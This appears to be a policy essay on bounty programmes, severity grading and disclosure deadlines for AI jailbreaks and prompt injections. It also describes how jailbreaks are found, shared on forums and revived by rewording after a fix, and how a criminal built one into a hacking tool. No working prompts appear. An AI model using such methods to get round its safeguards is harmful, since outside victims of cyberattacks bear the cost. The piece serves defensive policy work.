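Here T is the vendor's loss from a breach, W is what an attacker expects to gain, and r is the value of recognition to an ethical hacker. There are n ethical hackers and m attackers, with effort costs c_w and c_b respectively, and K is the probability that a severe bug remains at release.

In the formula, recognition partly replaces cash, so confidentiality terms affect pay. Each extra dollar's worth of recognition lowers the company's best bounty by 50 cents. Suppose an NDA stops testers from getting credit that was worth $10,000 to them. The company's best response is to raise the bounty by only $5,000, which leaves the testers $5,000 worse off, so they search less hard.

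Small private programmes also do best in the model. With 10 attackers, the best number of experts to invite is about 5, and with 100 it is about 50, because each new invitation lowers the other experts' chance of winning, so they put in less effort. Maillart and colleagues found that companies should keep recruiting. The apparent conflict may arise because all experts are identical in the basic model, whereas Maillart and colleagues think crowds work because people have different skills.

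In the basic model, a vendor with a bounty releases its product earlier, so customers get it with more bugs. Gal-Or and colleagues warn against giving this result too much weight, because the effect can disappear if fixes are slow. However, Moussouris has seen something similar in practice. She told Lawfare that very small companies were trying to use bounties to replace their own security work.

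The model fits jailbreaks less well than it fits software bugs. T includes only the vendor's own losses, but most victims of a cyberattack planned with a jailbroken AI system would be outsiders. If the developer bore a tenth of the harm, its most profitable bounty could be far lower than the public would want. The model also assumes that the vendor gets the full benefit when an ethical hacker reports a bug first, but a developer may be able to fix a jailbreak only partly.

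### Unpaid finders

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak programme pays nothing, so the finder's main reward is credit for a publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's own warning that, without a well-paid, legitimate channel, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

They don't cite a case in which this has happened. The fear is reasonable, though, because underground buyers pay at least as much for software exploits as legitimate bounties do, according to research by Allodi that Oyama and colleagues cite. A more familiar problem is people posting jailbreaks publicly, as Pliny the Liberator did with Fable 5.

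Money may matter less to honest finders. Oyama and colleagues also cite Sridhar and Ng, who examined more than 3,800 months of HackerOne programmes, found that higher bounties attracted relatively few extra reports, and concluded that researchers are motivated mainly by other things. If that holds for jailbreaks, the right to publish could bring in more reports than a modest reward would. Someone already willing to deal with criminals would compare the reward with the criminals' price, so the right to publish would do little to deter them.

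Paying nothing also discourages people who submit junk in the hope of a reward. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Its maintainer had acknowledged months earlier that even reducing the reward would put off some highly skilled researchers.

An unpaid finder can't properly negotiate either. Anthropic's security rules forbid researchers to demand payment as a condition of disclosure, and HackerOne lists withholding findings until paid as an example of conduct that may not count as good faith. These rules guard against extortion, but they also leave someone with a valuable jailbreak to hand it over and hope for credit. A small fixed award might be a reasonable compromise. Anthropic already pays $100 at its discretion for security reports that lead only to a documentation change, and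 a serious cyber jailbreak is surely worth at least that much.

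## Receiving and grading reports

The developer has to acknowledge each report, reproduce the flaw and check whether someone else has already reported it. Staff then judge how severe the flaw is, decide on a reward, arrange a fix and tell the finder the result.

### From arrival to reply

The table compares the published rules of Anthropic's open security bounty with those of Anthropic's closed bounty for biological jailbreaks.

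| Step | Open security bounty | Closed jailbreak bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Within three business days | No published deadline |
| Proof | Steps that staff can repeat, and a working demonstration | Detailed, accurate answers to a set of harmful questions |
| Duplicates | Only the first reproducible report earns a reward | The jailbreak must be "novel" |
| Reply | Anthropic confirms valid flaws and tries to keep the finder updated | No published commitment |

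Testers in the closed programme may still hear back sooner, since Anthropic limited entry partly so that it could give timely feedback. But an open programme can also be fast. The curl project's bounty, which was open to anyone, received 477 reports between 2019 and late 2024. Stenberg, who founded curl and ran the programme, reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier posts that the median time to a first response was under an hour. The team typically took 36 hours to decide that a report described a real security problem.

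Checking for duplicates is hard because several reports may have one underlying cause. Anthropic pays one reward per cause. In May 2026 it was already working on a broad fix for ways to bypass the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, and warned researchers that it would probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. Duplicate jailbreaks are even harder to identify, because two jailbreak prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness, and Anthropic's published terms don't define "novel".

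Stenberg finds judging severity at least as hard as confirming the flaw. Finders usually think a flaw is several degrees worse than his team does, and the team sometimes imposes a rating against the finder's wishes. The reward often depends on this rating. In July 2026 GitHub (2026) replaced its ranges of rewards with a single figure for each severity level, so a flaw rated "high" in its public programme now earns $3,000 more than one rated "medium".

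### How AI changed the volume of reports

About 15% of curl's first 477 reports described real vulnerabilities, and another 19% described ordinary bugs. The team could usually dismiss the rest in minutes. In 2025 the share of real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By July of that year, about a fifth of reports were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for reports that people had generated with AI and not checked. These were often long and convincing, so they took much longer to disprove.

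Three or four people each spent perhaps half an hour, and sometimes up to three hours, on every report. One report in 20 described a real vulnerability, so the team spent at least 30 hours for each one it found.

Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also ridiculed them in public, which helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved from HackerOne to GitHub's reporting tool.

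Reports dropped off in February, but curl had ended its rewards and moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so it isn't clear which change caused the drop. The team disliked GitHub's tool, partly because it couldn't publish rejected reports, and returned to HackerOne in March without bringing back the rewards. Reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes them as much better. The share that identified real vulnerabilities recovered to 15% or 16%, even though almost every report now showed signs of AI help.

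Ending the bounty may have deterred some people who sent junk reports, but it probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, so better AI tools are a more likely cause.

The improvement also caused difficulties, because a valid report takes more work than an invalid one. Someone has to write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared and draft an advisory. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg, in *The pressure*, worried about his own health and his colleagues'. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg says the break caused no emergencies (*What the bliss taught us*, 2026), and he counted only seven reports in the first week back, one of them a real vulnerability (*Daniel's week*, 2026). An AI developer could hardly refuse reports for a month if its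 newest model had a universal jailbreak.

Bounty platforms are receiving more reports, both valid and invalid. According to Rice, in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, HackerOne received 46,947 reports in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and the valid share stayed at about a quarter. Valid reports therefore rose from roughly 6,700 to 11,700, and invalid ones from roughly 20,000 to 35,000. By the third quarter, volume was 130% higher than a year before.

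Reports to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Google had received more outside reports about its Chrome browser by March than in all of 2025. At Wordfence, a security company that pays for flaws in WordPress software, the share of reports whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% in late 2025 to about 66% the following spring, according to its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). The true share may be higher, since people reporting flaws to curl quickly stopped admitting that they had used AI.

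Some programmes have temporarily closed. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April, and the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also stopped taking submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that AI was finding flaws faster and upsetting the balance between discovering and fixing them.

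Open programmes have suffered more than closed ones. Lee, who runs triage at HackerOne, attributes this in *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026) to people who simply operate automated tools. Programmes covering open-source code get especially many duplicate reports, because several people run similar scanners on the same code. An open jailbreak programme could face the same problem, since anyone with a catalogue of known jailbreaks can try them all on a new model on its release day, as 0DIN did with Fable 5.

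### Filters introduced in 2026

HackerOne now requires researchers to verify their identity before reporting to a paid programme, while unpaid programmes remain open to all. Anthropic's security bounty presumably falls under the new rule, but its unpaid cyber channel may not. Identity checks make it harder for banned people to return under another name, a problem curl has had, but they also exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

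GitHub limits newcomers to its public programme to four initial reports while they establish a record. It has also created a permanent invitation-only programme, where a critical flaw earns at least $30,000, compared with $10,000 in the public one. Researchers can qualify for the private programme with one critical finding or seven low-severity ones in the public programme, among other routes.

Several companies have become stricter about proof. GitHub wants a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, and expects researchers to check any AI tool's output. Anthropic may close AI-written reports that turn out to be false or purely theoretical. Google has told people who find Chrome bugs to send a short report with a way to reproduce the bug, according to SecurityWeek. AI has made long explanations easy to write, so a demonstration is now much better evidence than a polished report.

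HackerOne also has AI agents that close obvious spam, duplicates and reports outside a programme's rules, and they handle nearly half of all reports. Lee says they match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions, although that is the company's own measurement. A person reviews a closed report if the researcher comments on it. If agents closed 25,000 reports in a month and got 1% of them wrong, 250 reports would stay closed by mistake unless the researchers noticed and objected.

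### Why jailbreaks are harder to prove

Staff can usually confirm a software bug by running the finder's code. Confirming a jailbreak is harder because the model's answers vary from run to run, and someone must decide whether a dangerous-looking answer is correct.

Reports about hacking are easier to grade than reports about biological weapons, because staff can test an attack program on an isolated computer. Nobody can safely check instructions for making a biological weapon by following them, so a developer needs specialists to read the answers. A model may still give wrong answers after its safeguards have failed, and recognising confident but false claims about biology takes expertise. Similarly, curl's team had to study long, well-written reports before finding that they were false. Few people have the necessary expertise in biology, and the developer can't send dangerous answers to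 just anyone.

The usual demand for proof also works badly here, because strictly requiring it would encourage finders to collect and send complete weapons instructions. Barton-Cooper redacted the answers in his report to xAI, which was responsible but would have made them harder to assess. A developer could instead ask for the prompt, the model version, the number of attempts and how many worked, and then generate the answers itself.

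### How often must an attack work?

OpenAI requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time. This lets staff check a reported attack in a few attempts and filters out flukes that a finder saw once and could never repeat.

But attackers can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly or by targeting many people. Twenty independent attempts at 5% give a 64% chance of at least one success. In the earlier hotel example, if 10,000 travellers' agents read the page with the planted line, a 5% success rate would mislead about 500 of them. OpenAI's threshold would exclude this attack, but not one that worked half the time on a single traveller.

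The threshold is also less precise than it looks. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts its staff make. If they tried an attack ten times and required five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 60% would fail the check about 17% of the time, and one with a rate of 40% would pass about 37% of the time.

Dropping the threshold to 5% would require more testing, because staff would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack with that success rate work even once. That is quick if a computer can judge the results, for example by checking whether an agent sent an email, but slow if a biologist has to read every answer. OpenAI could keep the 50% rule for small rewards and accept less reliable attacks when many people are exposed or the harm is serious.

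### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, after the dispute with the US government over Fable 5, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It worked on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other industry partners. In late November Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft, and no revised version seems to have appeared.

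The scale has four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique needs less effort and less skill with AI models to mount an attack |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

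A jailbreak might score high on capability gain, which concerns expertise in hacking, but low on ease of weaponisation, which concerns expertise in using AI models. For example, its output might impress professional hackers but take a very skilled prompter to produce. Capability gain is lower if many of the answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones.

Adding the four scores gives a level from 0 to 4: informational, low, medium, high or critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, and Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit". On a truly logarithmic scale, adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying risks, because log *a* + log *b* = log *ab*. Multiplying makes some sense here because a broad technique does more damage if it is also easy to use. A jailbreak with no capability gain automatically gets level 0,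 even if it is widely known.

Staff may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because there is no near-term fix, because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, or because a single answer is alarming enough by itself. The rule prevents a company from softening the rating after the scores are in, but it doesn't stop anyone from choosing low scores to begin with.

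Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time, so a rating needs a date. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have been serious in December 2021 gets level 0 today. The ban on lowering scores presumably applies only within one assessment, since otherwise a jailbreak's rating could never fall as ordinary tools improved.

### How publication changes the score

If a trusted reporter posts a previously confidential jailbreak on X, the jailbreak's discoverability score rises from zero to the maximum. That could move it up a level even though the model hasn't changed.

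This is mainly a reason to keep the jailbreak secret until the developer fixes it. Once it no longer works on a model, its capability gain for attackers using that model should be zero, and publication would matter only for other models on which it still works.

The scoring could also mislead governments that compare companies. If two developers' models had the same flaw, but one developer bound its testers with an NDA and the other let them publish, the first could report a lower severity solely because of the NDA.

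A trusted reporter's silence doesn't guarantee that nobody else knows about a jailbreak. Anthropic gives its highest discoverability score to jailbreaks so easy to find that they are effectively public, but the draft doesn't specify how to score one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential. It should surely still score high, because the next person to find it may be less trustworthy. Developers could also publish the discoverability score separately from the other three, so that readers could see how much of a low rating depended on secrecy.

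### Who checks the developer's grade

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but object that developers still grade their own failures, often using rubrics that outsiders can't see. Companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to decide that a jailbreak was minor or not quite universal. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has found that developers listen to its reports but dispute the severity and don't guarantee action.

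Finders have the opposite incentive, and curl's experience suggests that they routinely exaggerate, so a disagreement doesn't by itself show that the developer is wrong. Like other software projects, curl also grades its own flaws, but it aims to publish every report it has dealt with, including the ones it rejected, so anyone can read the argument and decide who was right. Testers in the closed jailbreak bounties can't show their reports to anyone.

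Companies apply different standards. OpenAI pays for prompt injections that hijack a user's agent. GitHub generally doesn't count a prompt injection as a vulnerability if the injection arrives in material that the user chose to give an AI tool, because GitHub considers trusting that material to be the user's decision. Both positions are defensible, and finders can read them in advance, whereas the rubrics for biological jailbreaks are hidden.

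Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for a specialist to tell whether a jailbreak counts as severe. A finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled that expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, which would be counted in published totals. In the long run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an outside organisation to grade every report by one standard, with specialists checking the dangerous answers.

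Developers have a reasonable case for some secrecy. Anthropic keeps its biological test questions confidential, and leaking a full marking guide would probably be worse than leaking the questions, because the guide would describe what a correct answer contains. Testers who had the guide could also try to satisfy it rather than obtain a dangerous answer, as some exploited the automated grading in Anthropic's 2024 test.

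Most of this concerns the test questions and model answers rather than the grading standard. A company testing the children's homework tutor could announce that a jailbreak counts as severe if it produces a complete, accurate essay on at least eight of ten set topics, without revealing the topics or the model essays. The CJS draft already does something similar for hacking. An appeal would still require someone outside the company to see the secret material, but developers already show their test questions to the testers they accept and could show them to one more expert under the same NDA.

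## Setting the disclosure deadline

A disclosure deadline is the date on which a finder will publish a flaw whether or not the developer has fixed it. It gives the developer time to work on a fix in private while preventing indefinite delays to publication. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, states the deadline in its first message to the developer.

A deadline works only if the finder is free to publish. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends publishing unfixed flaws partly because finders who have no responsible way to do so often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act. A tester who has signed an NDA with no end date can't go public, so she has to rely on the company's goodwill.

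### The limits for software

In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It still has that rule, but it usually publishes sooner if there is evidence of attacks, and later if a flaw requires changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help. Some people thought the limit was too long from the start. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

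Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch almost ready, after it had published Apple and Microsoft flaws that the companies had not fixed in time, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days even if a patch came out sooner. Willis (2021) announced the current policy, under which Project Zero withholds technical details for 30 days after a patch if the vendor releases it on time.

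Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy gives a vendor 90 days to patch a flaw. If the vendor issues a patch in that time, Project Zero waits 30 days before publishing the details, so the details of a flaw patched on day 47 come out on day 77. If the vendor has no patch by day 90 and no grace period, Project Zero publishes the details then. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days to patch it instead of 90.

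By 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7% of the vulnerabilities reported by Google's Project Zero within its deadline, according to Security Magazine. That suggests deadlines work, but there is no comparison group, and vendors may take a report from Google more seriously than one from a stranger.

Other finders have chosen quite different deadlines. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days with no extensions, or seven if attackers are using the flaw. Some open-source security mailing lists allow an embargo of at most 14 days, as Dahlman (2026) notes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*.

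### Whether AI has shortened them

AI tools make it more likely that two people will find the same flaw at about the same time. In August 2026 *Policy Pulse* reported that an AI system built by the security firm Mandiant had found more than 100 critical vulnerabilities in two days while the firm was responding to a single incident. If a defender's tool can do that, an attacker's probably can too, which makes it harder to keep a flaw secret for 90 days.

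But AI also gives vendors more to repair. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, argues that AI is exposing decades of neglected flaws and upsetting the balance between discovery and repair, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026). The curl team, for example, was so overloaded that it refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. A growing backlog is a reason to lengthen deadlines, even though faster discovery is a reason to shorten them.

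So far, none of these organisations seems to have shortened its standard deadline because of AI. But since July 2025, Project Zero has been trialling a policy of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product are affected and when the deadline expires. It keeps the technical details secret for as long as before. Willis (2025) says the trial also covers Big Sleep, Google's AI bug-finding project.

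Some much shorter deadlines from 2026 are for users to patch their systems, rather than for finders to publish. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch a flaw in a product from the software company Ivanti, *Policy Pulse* reported.

Dahlman also discusses the worry that someone might paste an embargoed flaw into a chatbot whose developer trains on users' conversations. He thinks a 14-day embargo would end long before a new model could learn about the flaw. A 120-day embargo would leave a smaller margin.

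### Why neither extreme works

The economists Arora, Telang and Xu modelled a vendor that decides when to patch and a public body that decides when to publish. The vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, so the public body can reduce total harm by setting a deadline. But the model's numerical simulations suggest that instant disclosure is worse than waiting, according to Guo, Yang and Babar (2020) in *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay*.

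Nizovtsev and Thursby reached a conclusion more favourable to full disclosure. According to Guo and colleagues, the pair used game theory to show that full disclosure can be an equilibrium, meaning that a finder can't do better by switching to secrecy while everyone else behaves as before. The pair also thought the pressure on vendors might improve software in the long run.

Full disclosure makes most sense when attackers probably know about the flaw already, the vendor ignores private reports, and users can protect themselves without a patch. Jailbreaks rarely meet the last condition. Someone who reads about a flaw in their email server can switch the server off, but the likely victims of a cyberattack can't switch off an attacker's access to a jailbroken model. This also weakens the case for copying the seven-day rule. If criminals are using a jailbreak, the developer should act at once,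 but publishing the prompt would mostly help other criminals.

A simple formula captures the trade-off:

H = s × A + p × B

The expected harm from an unfixed flaw depends on how many days an attacker is expected to know about it secretly, how many days it is public before the fix, and how much harm is done per day in each case. The daily harm is normally much larger once the flaw is public, because every attacker can then use it. A later deadline tends to increase the time an attacker secretly knows about the flaw, while an earlier one risks leaving it public and unfixed for longer.

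Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker independently finds the flaw. The chance that an attacker has found it after t days is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which is about 13% after 14 days, 36% after 45 and 60% after 90.

Suppose also that the developer needs at least 30 days to fix the flaw, uses all the time it is given beyond that, and takes a year if there is no deadline. If s is 1 and p is 10, the results are:

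| Finder publishes | Developer fixes | Expected days in secret use (A) | Days public but unfixed (B) | Harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Day 30 | 0 | 30 | 300 |
| Day 7 | Day 30 | 0.3 | 23 | 230 |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Never | Day 365 | 269 | 0 | 269 |

Doubling the deadline from 45 to 90 days more than triples the harm, because an attacker is more likely to find the flaw and has longer to use it. But a deadline that is too short is worse than one that is somewhat too long. If the fix needed 60 days, the 45-day deadline would leave the flaw public and unfixed for 15 days, and the harm would rise from 9 to 159, while under the 90-day deadline it would stay at 31.

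Nobody seems to have measured the daily chance that a jailbreak will be rediscovered, and it must vary enormously between models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a search that combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search, at a cost of more than $14,200, found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

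Keeping one Grok jailbreak secret for 90 days would therefore protect very little, since an attacker could find another for less than the price of a video game. Secrecy is worth more for a model that is hard to break, but people have rediscovered jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in September 2025, and Pliny the Liberator later published one based on similar ideas he had developed independently.

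### What "fixed" means for a model

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can deploy a new classifier for all users within hours or days of finishing it, though building and checking the classifier can take longer. After the US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier against the reported jailbreak, and the model was back on 1 July, 19 days later. That period included work with the government, so the classifier may have taken much less time.

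The fix blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic said that what got through wasn't detailed enough to help an attacker. A quick fix for a jailbreak is unlikely to do much better.

Blocking the exact prompt in a report isn't enough. When GPT-4o was a current model, Pliny told VentureBeat that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever fully patched any of his jailbreaks. When someone told him a prompt had stopped working, he could revive it by retrying a few times or changing a couple of words. This is his own account, and the tests Hall described suggest that models have since become much harder to break. But a developer should still try close variants before it calls a jailbreak fixed.

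Some weaknesses come from the model's abilities. Hacking skills are dual use, so no classifier will separate defenders from attackers perfectly. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. An embargo that lasts until there is a complete fix may therefore never end.

Software security researchers have rules for vendors that fix a flaw incompletely or decline to fix it. Since 2020, Project Zero has added the details of an incomplete fix to the existing report without setting a new deadline, so a vendor can't delay disclosure with a series of partial patches. VulnCheck may abandon its timeline if a vendor says it doesn't intend to fix the flaw or issue an advisory. Similarly, an AI developer that rejects a jailbreak report as out of scope has arguably given up its claim to an embargo, although the finder would still have to withhold anything dangerous.

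Open-weight models are the hardest case, because people can download and run their own copies. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall the old one. Even ordinary patches spread slowly. In *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025), Chen and van der Ham-de Vos review attempts to warn the owners of vulnerable computers. They report that 57% of the flaws were mitigated in one attempt, which followed the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Those owners had good reason to install the patch, but someone planning to misuse an open-weight model would want to keep the vulnerable copy.

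Companies that host open-weight models for customers can add their own classifiers, so some advance notice is still useful. Finding the flaw before release would be much better, because the developer could still delay the model.

Reasonable terms for the three cases might look like this:

| Case | Clock starts | What counts as fixed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, and a classifier can block the jailbreak | The developer has enough detail to reproduce it | The jailbreak and close variants fail in repeated tests | 30 days |
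| Weakness with no full fix | The same | The success rate, or the usefulness of the answers, falls below a level set in advance | 90 days, with no restart for a partial fix |
| Open weights already released | The developer and the main hosting companies have the report | Hosts have added safeguards and a safer version is available, though old copies stay vulnerable | 45 days |

No programme has adopted these numbers. Thirty days is somewhat longer than Anthropic took over Fable 5, although Anthropic was under unusual pressure. People who find software vulnerabilities often wait another 30 days for users to install a patch, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install. Ninety days gives the developer time to retrain a model or redesign its safeguards. Forty-five days gives several hosting companies time to act, although no one can repair the old copies.

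The disclosure period should start before the developer has agreed how severe the flaw is. Otherwise the developer could extend the embargo by being slow to assess it.

These deadlines are for publishing a general account of the flaw, and the full prompt may have to stay secret for longer. With ordinary software, one date can usually serve as the deadline for the fix and the date for publishing the details. Jailbreaks may need separate dates, because the most dangerous ones need to be fixed fastest but also require the most caution in publishing details.

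Developers could use severity scales to set deadlines for fixes, with a maximum repair time for each level. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It didn't give a number of days for less severe jailbreaks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released the first version of its severity framework for jailbreaks that get past cybersecurity safeguards.

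### The deadlines AI programmes state

Mozilla's 0DIN has the most detailed published terms, last updated in October 2026. For flaws in AI applications, such as a prompt injection that leaks a customer's data, it gives the vendor up to 120 days. If three attempts to reach the vendor over two weeks fail, 0DIN publishes the flaw within 30 days.

0DIN sets no disclosure date for flaws in the models themselves. It publishes once it decides, "in our sole discretion", that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. This avoids publishing a jailbreak that still works, but removes the pressure that a deadline is supposed to create. A developer can keep a flaw secret indefinitely by not fixing it. A flaw can also stay secret indefinitely if it still affects a popular open-weight model, which nobody can recall, even if every hosted model is safe.

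0DIN could have a commercial interest in either withholding jailbreaks or publishing them. An unpublished jailbreak may make the scanner it sells more valuable. But Guo and colleagues cite research by Kannan and others which found that a business selling protection against vulnerabilities always has an incentive to leak them, because leaks frighten more people into subscribing. These incentives may not affect 0DIN's decisions, but a fixed disclosure date would give people less reason to suspect that they do.

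0DIN is more generous than the OpenAI and Anthropic biology bounties to researchers whose reports it doesn't buy. They have to keep the details confidential during validation, which normally takes two weeks, and for longer only if they sign a contract with 0DIN. In the biology bounties, a rejected report can stay secret forever.

The developers' own programmes are vaguer about deadlines. OpenAI's 90 days for ordinary security flaws is only a target. The rules of Anthropic's open security bounty don't specify a number of days, and its Cyber Jailbreak programme has no published default deadline if the two sides can't agree on one.

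Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers alone set the timetable for updating safeguards. They propose a "limited embargo" run by an independent organisation but don't specify its length. They also want that organisation to publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks. Publishing these times should probably come first, because the best deadline depends heavily on how much time a fix needs, as the worked example above shows, and outsiders have almost no data on that.

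### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

Pliny the Liberator has tried both immediate publication and open-ended secrecy. SecurityWeek reported that he announced his jailbreak of Fable 5 on X, with screenshots, shortly after the model's release. In July 2026 he said he had a technique that worked on all the leading models, but he withheld it.

Pliny doesn't appear to have released the technique, and no developer appears to have confirmed receiving it or announced a fix. The technique may still work, or safeguards may have since blocked it without anyone saying so.

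Outsiders also cannot check whether Pliny's technique ever worked on every leading model. FAR.AI's search, published on 29 July, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that a single technique for all four would be difficult to find, but FAR.AI used only publicly documented methods, and Pliny may have had a new one. The UK's AISI had also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch.

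It was safer for Pliny to withhold the technique than to post it on the day he found it. But if he never told the developers, they had no chance to fix the problem, and anyone else who found the technique could have used it. He could have reported it privately and then, as Project Zero now does, announced only which models were affected, when he had told each developer, and the date of his next public statement. Fixing that date would have prevented the slowest developer from keeping everyone else waiting.

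## Deciding how much to publish about a jailbreak

When an embargo ends, the finder still has to decide how much to reveal. They can announce that a jailbreak exists without explaining it, or explain the general idea without printing the prompt. The table lists six levels of detail, roughly from least to most dangerous.

| What the finder publishes | What defenders gain | What the public gains | What attackers gain |
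|---|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists | A reason to look for it | Evidence that safeguards failed | Knowledge that success is possible |
| Which systems it affects | Developers know whether they must act | Buyers can compare products | A target |
| Its general class | Enough to test similar attacks and search old logs | Little | A starting point, useful mainly to skilled people |
| Redacted results, such as the number of test questions answered | A measure of severity | Evidence that the problem is serious | An idea of whether the jailbreak is worth finding |
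| Full prompts | Material for testing a fix or training a classifier | A way to check the claim | An attack that anyone can copy |
| Working code | A way to repeat the test on many models | Almost nothing | Attacks on a large scale, and perhaps new jailbreaks when the old one fails |

The order isn't strict. Redacted results often help attackers less than the name of the jailbreak class does, especially if the model is as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.5.

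Many researchers publish some details of a jailbreak and withhold others. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, names the general kinds of jailbreak that worked but omits the exact prompts, which other researchers can request. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a review of published attacks, explains how they work without reproducing prompts, harmful answers or code. It argues that a clear summary of public work helps defenders more than attackers, since a serious attacker could read the original papers.

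### The case for holding back

Finding a universal jailbreak can take an expert days, but once the full prompt is published, anyone can copy it in seconds without understanding why it works. Publication therefore raises a jailbreak's score on Anthropic's severity scale.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best historical evidence of how jailbreak prompts spread. It covers 1,405 prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 accounts, most of which shared only one, but 28 accounts kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. Five prompts worked about 95% of the time on the versions of ChatGPT then available, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days.

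OpenAI did respond, and on the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. But changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. A published prompt can therefore still help attackers after the developer blocks its original wording.

Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, as in Gray Swan's competition. If a finder publishes a prompt as soon as the first developer has fixed its model, users of the other models may remain exposed.

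More recent evidence shows that criminals use shared jailbreaks, though it's less clear how much publication helps them. In March 2026 a criminal calling himself Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum about getting past Claude's safeguards. By June, according to *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026), he was advertising a tool that scanned websites for weaknesses and had the jailbreaks built in. A jailbreak can evidently become a product within three months, but Trim wrote both the tutorial and the tool, so he didn't need the published tutorial to build the tool. A detailed reply from another forum user, who confirmed that the methods worked, is better evidence that others learned from him.

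Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, which tracks online threats, told IT Brew that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram (*Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*). A prompt posted on one site can quickly reach people who would never have looked for it there.

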